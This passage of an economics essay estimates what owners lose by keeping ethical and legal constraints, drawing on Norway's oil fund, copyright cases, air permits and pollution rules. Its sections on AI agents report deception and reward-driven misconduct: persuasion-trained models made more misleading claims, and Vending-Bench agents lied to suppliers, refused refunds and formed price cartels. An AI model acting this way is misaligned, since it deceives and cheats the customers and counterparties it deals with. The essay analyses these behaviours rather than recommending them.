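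More recent research suggests that the excluded companies' shares, as a group, returned about 5% a year more than their risk would predict. Berle, He and Ødegaard (2025), in *The stock market and corporate consequences of the ethical exclusions*, studied the 189 companies that the fund excluded at some point between 2004 and 2021. The fund's loss could still be tiny, because these companies were a small part of the market. If they made up 2% of the index, an extra 5% on them would add only 0.1 percentage points to the fund's return. The fund had about ten thousand other companies to invest in, so its best permitted portfolio was only slightly worse than the best one it could have held without the exclusions.

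The same is true of the exclusion Norwegians now argue about most. The fund can't hold 14 defense companies that make components of nuclear weapons, and Reuters' *Norway wealth fund may invest in top defence firms after 21-year ban* put their combined value at about $1 trillion. According to Berle and colleagues, the fund sells about 1.5% of a company's shares when it excludes the company. Stakes of that size in all 14 would be worth about $15 billion in total, less than 1% of the fund.

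### Refusing to invest and refusing to act

These figures measure what it costs the fund to avoid investing in companies whose products or conduct it objects to, not what it costs a company to behave well. Tjøtta (2026), in *Fra ekspertetikk til folkemoral*, explains that the fund's ethical rules are based on complicity, and that the standard example is opening the door for a bank robber. In that example, the fund's figures correspond to what the accomplice gives up by refusing to help, and the robber could give up far more by not robbing the bank.

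Share prices add to the difficulty. If investors know that a company makes large profits from bribery and expect the bribery to continue, they bid up its shares until new buyers earn only an ordinary return. The fund could then exclude the company at no cost, even if bribery had doubled the company's profits. A competitor that refused to pay bribes would still lose the contracts.

The error can also go the other way. If many investors avoid a company, its shares may become cheap and earn more for whoever buys them. The fund then gives up a return that comes from other investors' scruples rather than from anything the company does. Berle and colleagues found no sign that the fund causes this by itself. Share prices dipped for a day when it announced an exclusion, then recovered. Only 14% of the exclusions ended because the company had changed enough, so most of the conduct and products the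 fund objected to apparently continued.

In 2024 the fund sold out of 49 companies because it expected their poor handling of social or environmental problems to hurt their value, according to NBIM's *Responsible investment 2024*. These sales aren't part of a values tax, because a growth maximizer that expected the same would sell too.

The figures do show that a large owner can keep a side constraint for many years at little cost when it has thousands of close substitutes for what it rules out. An AI owner that turns down one supplier among many is in a similar position, but one that refuses to use the only weapon that would win a war has no substitute.

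### The pause and the proposed rules

On November 4, 2025, Norway's parliament asked the government to review the fund's ethical rules. Three days later the government appointed a committee and issued temporary rules that stopped new exclusions. Norges Bank could still press companies to change, vote at their meetings and sell shares under its ordinary mandate. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance, in *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025), cited the most serious security situation since the Second World War, more complex supply chains and the growing difficulty of telling civilian and military technology apart. The fund had also faced criticism that year over its stakes in Israeli companies involved in the war in Gaza.

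Exclusions may have another cost that is not included in the return figures. A government white paper, *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026), warned that others might see the fund as an expression of Norwegian foreign policy and react accordingly. If a foreign government retaliated, excluding one company could put the fund's other investments at risk.

The committee delivered its report, NOU 2026: 11, on October 15, 2026. According to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), the committee proposed that Norges Bank should normally try to influence a company first and exclude it only if that fails. The independent Council on Ethics would still assess companies but would no longer recommend what to do about them. The fund could also invest in nuclear weapons makers based in allied countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear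 powers, which in practice means American, British and French companies.

Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg, a former head of NATO, called it a paradox that Norway relies on NATO's nuclear weapons while its fund can't invest in the companies that help make them. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) quoted an objection from Fawzi Warsame, who leads the youth wing of Stoltenberg's own Labour Party: "We can't rely on earning money at the risk of wiping out humanity." Kirsti Bergstø, leader of the Socialist Left Party, said the world needs disarmament and that pausing the work of the fund's ethics council had been a mistake. The Red Cross called the proposed changes to the fund's ethics rules a life-threatening signal, according to *Sterke reaksjoner på foreslåtte etiske endringer i oljefondet* (Teknisk Ukeblad, 2026).

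Both sides may overestimate how much difference the fund's money would make. Its past exclusions had no lasting effect on share prices, so buying these shares probably wouldn't do much to strengthen NATO's deterrent or add to the world's arsenals. The critics have a better case if the exclusion is a side constraint, because the objection is then to sharing in the profits at all, however small the fund's effect.

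The proposals would also make the fund's other exclusions less like side constraints, because the bank would try persuasion first and then choose among several measures, which would give it more room to weigh ethics against returns. The government will make its own proposal after a public consultation. The ban on nuclear-weapons makers had lasted about twenty years at little cost to the fund, and it came into question when Norway grew more worried about its own defense.

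## What does it cost to obey the law and respect property?

Norway's fund gives up very little by not investing in companies whose conduct it objects to. A company that follows the rules itself could give up much more, because its rivals may gain customers, data or time by breaking them. Experiments with AI agents and the conduct of AI developers give some idea of how much.

### Selling without lying

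El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience with sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote competing versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by another language model, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winners. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

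They then matched each trained model against its untrained original, on products, candidates and stories it had not seen in training. Another AI model checked the messages for misleading claims. These results are for the second version of the training. A gain of 5 points means winning 55% of the contests instead of 50%.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Misleading messages before training | After training |
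|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception usually rose with success, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. The sales gain carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 56% of 925 comparisons.

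But deception can't explain most of the larger gains. The share of misleading pitches from Llama rose by 0.3 percentage points, so even if every additional misleading pitch turned a certain loss into a certain win, deception would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 points. By the same reasoning, it would account for at most about 3 of the 7.5 points for Qwen's social media posts. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. Unless the checker missed a lot of deception, or the lies became more persuasive, the models won mostly by writing more appealing messages.

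An owner who threw out every pitch the checker flagged would lose under 3% of them and keep nearly all of the gain. This is encouraging, but it only measures the cost of removing unintended lies. A growth maximizer would tell its AI to lie whenever lying helped, and El and Zou didn't test how much that would earn.

### Running a vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a longer test, in which an AI agent gets $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles refund requests. It is told to maximize its bank balance and is scored only on that. In a competitive version, the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can trade or make agreements with one another.

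Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results from September 2026. The balances below are averages from runs without competitors.

| Model | Final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
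| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about 30 times |

The last three models tested also played four Arena games against each other. GPT-6 Sol won three and averaged $10,530, while Opus 5.5 averaged $8,094 and Grok 4.7 averaged $7,930.

The most profitable model was honest, so lying isn't necessary for success in this test. Misconduct doesn't guarantee success either. In an Arena game in July, Claude Opus 5 colluded with rival agents and still finished about $400 behind GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechFeed. In an earlier comparison, GPT-5.5 refunded every customer who asked and still earned more than Claude Opus 4.7, which refunded nobody. GPT-5.5 took part in price cartels, though. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest earnings in February,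 also formed a cartel, Futurism reported.

These rankings can't show whether dishonesty is profitable, because the models also differ in skill. Opus 5.5 gave up collusion and earned 17% less than Opus 5, but that choice doesn't explain the gap, because both earned these amounts in runs with no competitors to collude with. A proper test would run the same model many times, with and without a ban on misconduct.

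Some individual lies do seem to have been profitable. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier had refused to sell for $1.00. It told a new supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. An honest request for $1.00 might have worked too, but the lie probably helped.

Refusing refunds saves money directly, but the simulation may exaggerate the benefit because real customers who are refused a refund may not come back. Andon Labs lists the season, the weather, the day of the week and the price among the factors that affect sales, but doesn't mention the machine's reputation.

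### Training on text that anyone may use

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it used without asking the copyright holders. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of public-domain or openly licensed text. They used it to train two models with 7 billion parameters each (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the first on 1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the second on 2 trillion. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar computing power. At this scale, a developer who used only open text gave up little or no performance.

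Using only open text probably costs more as models get larger, which a comparison at a small, equal amount of computing power doesn't show. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, which came out in the same year, on about 36 trillion tokens, or 18 times as many. A developer who wants that much data and accepts only open text has to repeat it, generate artificial text or buy licenses.

A milder restriction is to leave out only the text that publishers have asked developers not to use. Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters and found that respecting these requests barely reduced the models' general knowledge. In biomedicine, where a few large publishers hold much of the material, leaving out their text made the models worse. As with Norway's fund, the loss was larger where good substitutes were lacking.

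The law may not require either restriction. In June 2025, federal judge William Alsup ruled that the AI company Anthropic could legally train its models on books, including printed books it had bought and scanned. The ruling doesn't bind other courts. Alsup also ruled that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from the more than seven million pirated copies it had downloaded.

### Taking the books first and paying later

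Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books. Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated files, but it could keep its models.

Buying the books would have been much cheaper than the settlement. If a used book costs $30 to buy and scan (a guess), seven million copies would have cost about $210 million, a seventh of what the settlement cost. The main advantage of piracy was speed. Anthropic started downloading books in 2021 but didn't start buying and scanning printed books on a large scale until 2024.

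Those three years may have been worth more than the settlement. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in the month it settled, so the payment was about 0.8% of the company's value. A competitor that bought every book would have avoided the settlement, but it would have had to wait for the books or train on other text. Nobody has measured how much the early access helped Anthropic, so it isn't clear which company would have done better.

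The penalty was also very hard to predict. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work when the infringement is deliberate. For 480,000 books, the total could range from $360 million to $72 billion.

### Building before the permit arrives

Data centers need a lot of electricity, and a new connection to the grid can take years. Elon Musk's company xAI avoided some of the wait by bringing in gas turbines. It built its first data center in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days in 2024, and ran turbines there without air permits. The company and local officials said that temporary turbines didn't need permits for their first year. In July 2025 the county health department approved 15 of them, about a year after the first ones arrived.

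xAI then did something similar just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a data center called Colossus 2. The civil rights organization NAACP sued in April 2026. As Jones (2026), in *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*, explains, the NAACP alleges that xAI installed and ran 27 turbines between August and December 2025 without the required permits or the best available pollution controls.

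The court has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law, and the NAACP still has to prove the alleged violations. Judge Debra Brown refused the US Justice Department's request to dismiss the case on constitutional grounds on October 19, 2026, and rejected xAI's request for dismissal on October 30. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), she found that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air pollution plan.

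xAI plausibly saved about a year per site, though nobody knows when it would have received its permits. Under federal law, regulators have up to a year to decide on a complete application for a major new source of pollution, and preparing the application also takes time. If a one-year delay held back everything an owner had, it would lower the wealth ratio by about 2% when wealth doubles every 30 years, and by half when it doubles every year.

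An owner that obeys the law can apply for its next permit while it builds the current data center. The delay is then a level effect, meaning that the owner stays a year behind instead of losing another year with every data center. The delay lowers the owner's growth rate only if it can't plan ahead, for example because it has to see how one generation of data centers performs before it can design the next.

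### When breaking a rule pays

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people weigh crimes much as they weigh other risky choices. An owner who cares only about money will break a rule when

G > p × F

where G is the gain, p is the probability of having to pay the penalty and F is its size. If a shortcut earns $100 million and the fine is $300 million, the owner takes the shortcut unless the chance of paying is at least one in three.

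For this calculation, somebody has to bring a case and win it, even when the offense involves something as easy to see as gas turbines. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) calls lawsuits like the NAACP's an essential backstop when regulators fail to act. If the Justice Department had succeeded in blocking such suits, p would have fallen for every owner that regulators prefer to leave alone.

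Even a certain fine may be too small. The Clean Air Act allows penalties of up to about $124,000 a day for each violation, at the rate set in 2025. If a court counted 27 turbines as 27 violations and imposed the maximum for a full year, the total would be $1.2 billion. Now suppose a data center contains $10 billion worth of chips that become obsolete after five years. Leaving them idle for a year would waste $2 billion, so a growth maximizer that already had the chips would run the turbines and pay. (A careful owner would order the chips later, and would lose a year's lead instead.)

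A fine equal to the harm done, which is the usual economic standard, can still leave law-abiding owners poorer than offenders. Suppose two owners have 100 each. Every year, an illegal shortcut would earn either of them an extra 5 and do 3 worth of damage to other people. The government always catches offenders, fines them 3 and gives the money to the victims. The victims lose nothing, but the offender gains 2 a year. If all these amounts grow in proportion to wealth, the offender will be twice as rich as the law-abiding owner after about 35 years.

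The fine in this example works as a price. An owner who treats it as one can break the law, pay the fine and keep up with competitors, and might reasonably do so if lawmakers meant it as a fee. An owner who treats obedience to the law as a side constraint won't break it, and so pays a values tax of 2% of its wealth every year. Raising the fine above 5 removes this tax, but regulators then need to know how much the offender gains. If they catch only one offense in ten, the fine has to be above 50. For a very profitable offense, the required fine might be more than the offender owns.

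Excluding offenders from the market avoids much of this problem, because an offender that loses its business also loses whatever the offense earned. Suppose the shortcut still earns 5 a year, but the government has a one-in-ten chance each year of catching an offender and then takes everything it has. The expected loss in the first year is a tenth of 105, or 10.5, which is more than the 5 gained. An owner who takes the shortcut anyway has a 65% chance of being out of business within ten years, and its law-abiding rival can take over its customers. The penalty also grows automatically with the offender's size.

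Even exclusion deters offenders only if they are reasonably likely to be caught. In this example, the shortcut pays on average if the yearly chance of detection is below about 4.8%. At 1%, an offender has a 90% chance of going undetected for ten years, which would leave it 63% richer than its rival.

Less drastic penalties can also take away the gain from breaking the law. A court can order a company to switch off its turbines until it has permits. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent. If copyright cases ended the same way, a developer could no longer keep its model by paying for the data afterwards.

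Courts and governments may hesitate to shut down a company they depend on. Bot Mutiny reported that xAI, while trying to pause the NAACP's lawsuit, told a federal appeals court that the US military relies on its Grok model for targeting. An owner who breaks the rules early and grows quickly may be too important to shut down by the time a court reaches a verdict, and a fine may then be the only penalty left.

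## What does it cost to spare ecosystems?

xAI gained time by running turbines before it had air permits. Most polluters have had to wait and pay, and economists have been measuring what this costs them since the 1970s. Their results come from economies that grow by a few percent a year, and they mostly concern dirty air rather than lost forests. They are still the best evidence on what an owner gives up by sparing nature.

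### Pollution havens and the Porter hypothesis

According to the pollution haven hypothesis, strict environmental rules drive production to places with weaker ones. Clean production costs more, so a firm in a strict country loses sales to foreign competitors or moves its factories abroad. Economists call this movement leakage. If a steelworks closes in Germany and an equally dirty one opens elsewhere, Germany loses jobs and total emissions don't fall. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) point out in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* that this fear is strongest in countries that act before others do.

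The business scholar Michael Porter argued roughly the opposite in 1991. Pollution is often waste, because it contains materials the firm paid for. A firm that has to pollute less may look harder at its processes and find savings it had missed. The weak form of the Porter hypothesis is only that environmental rules prompt innovation. The strong form adds that the innovation more than repays the cost of complying, which makes the regulated firm more productive. The OECD also describes a narrow version, in which gains are more likely under market-based rules such as pollution taxes.

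Only the strong form could remove the values tax, and it depends on managers overlooking profitable improvements. Human managers plausibly do, but a growth maximizer with equally good AI would find the same savings without a rule prompting it to look. Those savings therefore wouldn't give a human-centered owner much of an edge.

### American factories under the Clean Air Act

Adam Jaffe and colleagues reviewed the early American evidence in 1995 and found little sign that environmental rules had done much harm to competitiveness. Compliance made up only about 2% of industry's costs on average, and other rich countries had environmental rules too.

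Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012) ran a much larger test in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*. Under the Clean Air Act, every American county gets a yearly grade for each of several pollutants. If a county fails the federal ozone standard, for example, its plants that emit ozone-forming pollution face much stricter rules than such plants in counties that pass. Their new equipment has to achieve the lowest possible emissions, whatever it costs. Greenstone and colleagues used nearly 1.2 million yearly plant records from 1972 to 1993 to compare polluting plants with cleaner ones nearby, and the same plants before and after their county's grade changed.

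Surviving polluters produced 2.6% less from the same labor, capital and materials when their county failed federal air-quality standards. This is an underestimate, partly because the data record sales in dollars, so a plant that makes less but charges more can look as productive as before. It also leaves out the worst-affected plants, which had closed. Correcting for both problems raises the loss to 4.8%, or about $21 billion a year in 2010 dollars.

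The average covers large differences between industries. Makers of organic chemicals lost about 17% and producers of metals other than iron lost 6.3%, while pulp and paper plants gained 2.5%. Refineries seemed to gain from carbon monoxide rules, which is some support for Porter.

Ready-mixed concrete shows why the correction for prices matters. In failing counties, concrete plants' revenue per unit of input hardly changed, but their prices rose by 2.7% and their physical output per unit of input fell by an estimated 3.3% (with a wide margin of error). Concrete is too heavy to truck very far, so most of a plant's competitors were under the same rule, and they could all charge more. An owner who cleaned up voluntarily would have had to match the prices of neighbors who hadn't, so the fall in physical output is a better guide to that owner's loss.

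In an economy where machines build machines and owners reinvest everything, 4.8% less output means a values tax of about 5% on returns, or slightly more because machines wear out. If human-centered owners start with half the world's wealth and pay this tax over the 8.5 e-foldings of growth that Earth's sunlight allows, their share falls to about 40%. It would fall to 19% if every industry were as hard to clean as organic chemicals.

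### Does innovation repay the cost?

Hundreds of researchers have since tested Porter's idea without settling it. Cohen and Tubb (2018) collected more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications on how environmental rules affect the productivity or competitiveness of firms and countries. The estimates varied widely in sign and statistical significance. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, pooled 58 papers and concluded that the evidence confirms the hypothesis overall. But they measured green innovation, so their result supports only the weak form. A firm that patents a new filter to comply with a rule may still be worse off than it would have been without the rule.

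Dechezleprêtre and Sato reach roughly the same conclusion. They found that environmental rules prompt clean inventions, but the benefits don't appear large enough to cover the regulated firms' costs. In the short run, the rules can reduce trade, jobs and productivity, mainly in a few industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. These effects are small compared with general trends in production.

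### Europe's carbon market

The European Union's Emissions Trading System, which started in 2005, caps the total emissions of power stations and large factories and lets them trade permits. It cut emissions by 10% between 2005 and 2012 and had either no significant effect or a positive effect on firms' economic results, according to the OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts*.

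Jonathan Colmer and colleagues compared regulated French manufacturers with similar unregulated ones, using records from 1996 to 2012. The regulated firms cut their emissions by 14% in the carbon market's first phase and 16% in its second, with no detectable fall in jobs, value added or output, according to the asset manager Mirova's summary of the paper, *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* The researchers also found no evidence that the firms had moved polluting production elsewhere; the firms had invested in equipment that used less energy.

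Economists had expected some leakage. In 2012, Christoph Böhringer and colleagues compared the work of a dozen groups of modelers, who predicted that between 5% and 19% of the emissions cut by rich countries would reappear elsewhere. Even at 19%, about four-fifths of the benefit would remain.

The innovation results again seem to fit the weak form of Porter's hypothesis. In 2016, Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre estimated that the market had raised regulated firms' low-carbon patenting by up to 10%. In Finland, energy-intensive firms in the market became more likely to introduce new products and processes, but their productivity didn't rise.

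Most of these studies cover years when permits were cheap and regulators gave many of them away, but the price rose sharply from 2017. IÉSEG's *How the EU Emissions Trading System is reshaping the workforce* describes a study of 2,337 European companies, which found that those covered by the market became more likely to cut staff after the rise, particularly private companies with high emissions. Frontier Economics (2026) reported that the chemical industry and several governments were pressing for a slower rise in carbon prices, more free permits or even the market's abolition. The chemical industry's involvement is probably no coincidence, since it was also the worst hit in the American data.

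### Why the averages are small

For most firms, pollution control is a minor expense next to wages, materials and energy. A factory also has reasons to stay near its workers, suppliers and customers. Moving to save 2% isn't worthwhile if the move costs 10%. Chemical and metal producers are different because pollution is closely tied to what they make, and their products are easy to ship and much the same wherever they come from.

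Governments also rarely pass rules that would ruin a large industry, and the EU gave extra free permits to the industries most likely to leave. Researchers can therefore measure only the effects of rules that governments thought their firms could survive. If a human-centered owner swore never to clear a forest, nobody would lobby to weaken that promise when it became expensive.

Comparing regulated with unregulated firms can also exaggerate the loss to regulated firms. If a regulated cement plant loses a customer to an unregulated plant nearby, the gap between them grows by twice the first plant's loss. For competing owners, this isn't really an error, because the ratio of their wealth also depends on the rival's gain.

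An industry can also do well while many of its firms do badly. The OECD notes that rules may drive out firms that can't cope and shift production toward more productive ones. That would satisfy a government but not the owners who were driven out, and the growth maximizer might take over their customers.

AI could weaken the ties that keep leakage low. A factory run by robots doesn't need a trained local workforce, so it could move to wherever energy and minerals are cheapest and permits are easiest to get. Leakage can also happen without anyone moving. If a human-centered owner declines to buy a forest, a growth maximizer can buy it for less and cut it down. To keep the forest standing, the owner has to buy and keep it, or persuade a government to protect it.

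### Leaving land alone

The cost of keeping the forest depends on how much the land could have earned. In Trammell and Korinek's case where AI has replaced labor, land earns 5% of income and machines earn the rest. If an owner leaves half its land wild, its output at first falls by only about 3.4%, because the machines can crowd onto the other half. But machines earn less when crowded, so the owner can't profitably accumulate as many. With the same technology and savings rate, its output settles at half that of a rival that builds on everything, though its long-run growth rate is the same.

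Duvenaud offered a bleaker picture in an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper he co-wrote about how people might slowly lose influence to AI. In his analogy, monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a human city, and some of them have human representatives who sincerely look after their interests. Companies and governments keep bidding for the forest or taxing it, and eventually even monkeys with index funds have to sell, then go broke paying rent. Duvenaud admits that the analogy is complicated. Its most worrying part is the rising rent, because it means the cost of sparing the forest grows with the economy instead of staying fixed.

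### Waste heat

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains the method, which uses government tables of what each industry buys from the others to work out how fast the economy's machines could reproduce themselves. *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, Forethought's interview with Binder, still puts growth at roughly one doubling a year under heavy regulation. Environmental rules like today's might therefore do little to slow such an economy.

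Fast growth would, however, also cause heat pollution, which no filter can remove. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. At 20 terawatts, this heat is trivial next to the roughly 122,000 terawatts of sunlight that the Earth absorbs. But a planet has to get warmer to shed more heat, so the Earth would warm if energy use kept growing. The table gives rough figures for how much.

| Energy use compared with today | Doublings | Waste heat compared with absorbed sunlight | Eventual effect |
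|---|---|---|---|
| 30 times | 5 | 0.5% | About 1°C of warming |
| 100 times | 7 | 1.6% | About 3°C of warming |
| 1,500 times | 11 | 25% | Oceans might start to evaporate without limit |
| 11,000 times | 13 | 180% | Average surface temperature of about 100°C |

The first two rows use the usual estimate that each extra watt per square meter eventually warms the surface by about 0.8°C. The third uses the most heat a hot, wet atmosphere can radiate, about 300 watts per square meter, compared with about 240 now. The last row ignores that limit and uses only the rule that radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature. Measured from absolute zero, water's boiling point is about 1.3 times the Earth's present average temperature, and 1.3 to the fourth power is about 2.8. The Earth would therefore have to radiate about 2.8 times as much heat as it does now, and industry would supply the extra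 heat, about 1.8 times the present amount.

If waste heat keeps doubling every 30 years, as it has recently, it will cause the first degree of warming in about 150 years. If it doubled every year, that would take five years. Water stores so much heat that the oceans would take about 19 years of annual doubling to reach boiling point, even if all the waste heat went into them, and forests would be gone long before then.

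These figures apply to energy sources such as fusion, which add heat that would not otherwise have reached the surface. Solar panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, so they add much less heat, but they take up land.

### How much time would destroying the biosphere save?

In the same online discussion, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that industry on Earth would by default boil the oceans soon after very powerful AI was created, and that owners who didn't take part might fall substantially behind. But he guessed that boiling the oceans would bring growth forward by much less than a year, depending on how fast owners could build industry in space. He also thought that protecting people through this period would be fairly cheap, especially if they were willing to live as software. Protecting people this way wouldn't help forests, and he acknowledged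 that most of the biosphere might be destroyed.

Nobody has measured the speed-up, but a simple calculation shows what Greenblatt's guess requires. Suppose a human-centered owner stops adding industry on Earth at 30 times today's energy use and sends the new machines its factories make into space instead. If putting machines there costs no more than putting them on Earth, the owner keeps growing as fast as before. If transport adds 10% to their cost, the owner falls 9% behind, a delay of about seven weeks if industry doubles every year. If transport doubles their cost, the delay is a year. The owner pays for transport only on machines it launches from Earth, not on those built in space. The growth maximizer also has to pay for transport when it runs out of room on Earth, and could then lose most of its lead.

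The owner needs to know how to build a self-sustaining industry in space by the time it reaches its limit on Earth. If it doesn't, it stops growing while its rival continues, and its wealth halves every year relative to the rival's. If the owner stopped at 30 times today's energy use and the rival went on to 11,000 times, the rival would be about 370 times as large. Greenblatt's guess is plausible if industry in space is ready in time, but far too optimistic if it is several years late.

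Restraint by one owner also does very little for the planet. If owners with half of all industry stop adding to the heat and the others keep doubling every year, the Earth reaches each temperature only about one year later. The restrained owners may have given up their position to gain that one year. Sparing the climate therefore requires all large owners to act together, and Greenblatt doubts that they would fail to coordinate once industry was about to boil the oceans.

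### A small share of the Sun

Once industry is in space, the Earth is a very small part of what owners could use. It intercepts about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight, or one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. An owner who surrounded the Sun with solar collectors and left a moving gap for the Earth would give up little more than that. With the collectors just inside the Earth's orbit, even a permanent gap along the whole orbit would lose about one part in 23,000. The Earth doesn't grow, so the loss is fixed and does not compound.

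The Earth contains about half the mass of the four rocky planets, so an owner short of metal rather than energy would give up much more by leaving it alone, at least until it could mine the giant planets or the Sun. *On Eating the Sun* notes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and that this mass is useful for making computers. An owner that keeps the Sun shining for the Earth's sake leaves most of this mass unused, but it could instead take the Sun apart and light the Earth artificially. Matching today's sunlight with fusion-powered lamps would take about nine million tonnes of hydrogen a year, and five billion years' supply would be about one part in 50 billion of the Sun's mass.

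An owner who cares about the Earth can easily bear a loss this small, but other owners may not accept it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, compares the Earth's share of sunlight to $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. Arnault would hardly miss the money, but he won't send it to you just because you ask. Similarly, a growth maximizer that controlled the space around the Sun would have no reason to let the Earth's share of sunlight through. Human-centered owners would have to buy that sunlight, and a seller who knows they will die without it can charge far more than it is worth to the seller.

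## Does respecting other people's rights slow growth?

People with rights can quit their jobs, start competing businesses, vote out a government or refuse to sell their land. Any of these can get in the way of an owner who wants to grow as fast as possible. But most countries where people have such rights are rich, and many economists think the rights helped make them rich. If so, respecting rights might slow a human-centered owner's growth little or not at all, at least while people do most of the work.

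### Inclusive and extractive institutions

Economists call a society's rules, including its laws and unwritten customs, "institutions." Acemoglu and Robinson (2019), in *Rents and Economic Development*, call economic institutions inclusive if they give incentives and opportunities to a broad cross section of society, and extractive if they don't. For example, a patent office that treats every inventor alike is inclusive, and a legal monopoly is extractive. Political institutions are inclusive if power is widely spread and the state is strong enough to enforce its rules, and extractive if either condition fails.

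People invest more when they expect to keep what they earn. Talent for invention and business also turns up in every class, so a country that lets anyone try will have more inventions and businesses. Elites may still oppose rules that protect earnings and let anyone compete, because a new industry can ruin an old one and make other people powerful. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites create such inclusive institutions only when the rest of society forces them to.

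Their best-known example is Korea. The North and the South had similar living standards in 1945, but the South protected private property and the North adopted central planning. Average income is now about 20 times higher in the South.

Another of their examples is Carlos Slim, who took over Mexico's telephone monopoly in 1990. The OECD estimated that the lack of competition cost Mexico 1.8% of its GDP a year from 2005 to 2009, but Slim became one of the richest people in the world. A values tax is a loss to one owner, and Slim would have been poorer if he had welcomed competitors, even though most Mexicans would have been better off. A government that taxes the whole economy has more reason to respect rights than a firm that profits from denying them.

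### Do better institutions make countries richer?

Rich countries can afford better courts, so the link between institutions and income doesn't show which causes which. In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson looked for something that had shaped countries' institutions but had no other effect on their income today, and chose the death rates of early European soldiers, sailors and bishops in the colonies. Where malaria and yellow fever killed most newcomers, few Europeans settled, and the colonial powers set up states to extract resources, as Belgium did in the Congo. Where Europeans could survive, as in New Zealand, they settled and demanded the rights they had at home. Adults who had grown up with these diseases were largely immune, so the diseases probably don't explain why the same countries are poor now.

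The study covered 64 former colonies, each scored from 0 to 10 on how well it protected investors from government seizure. One extra point multiplied income per person by about 2.6. Giving Nigeria institutions as good as Chile's would make it up to seven times richer in the long run. In an earlier version of the study, Acemoglu and colleagues attributed about three-quarters of the income differences among former colonies to institutions.

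Albouy (2012) objected that 36 of the 64 countries had death rates borrowed from other countries. The data also mixed bishops and laborers with soldiers on campaign, who died at higher rates. Albouy argued that the link between settler deaths and institutions is not robust after correcting these problems. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012) replied that he had dropped almost 60% of their sample, including all of Latin America, and that their result gets stronger when they limit the influence of extreme death rates. With so few countries left, a weaker result isn't surprising. But the data seem too rough to support an estimate as precise as a sevenfold gain.

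A second objection, which better data wouldn't answer, is that settlers brought their education as well as their laws. Edward Glaeser and colleagues argued in 2004 that schooling explains growth better than limits on rulers do, and that countries often get richer before they improve their political institutions. In their view, as summarized in NBER's *Democracy, Dictators, and Growth* (2004), East Asia owed its postwar success to dictators who chose good policies. South Korea fits this quite well, since it was mostly under authoritarian rule until 1987. If Glaeser and colleagues are right, a ruler can have fast growth by educating people and protecting investors, without giving anyone the power to remove him.

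### What democracy adds

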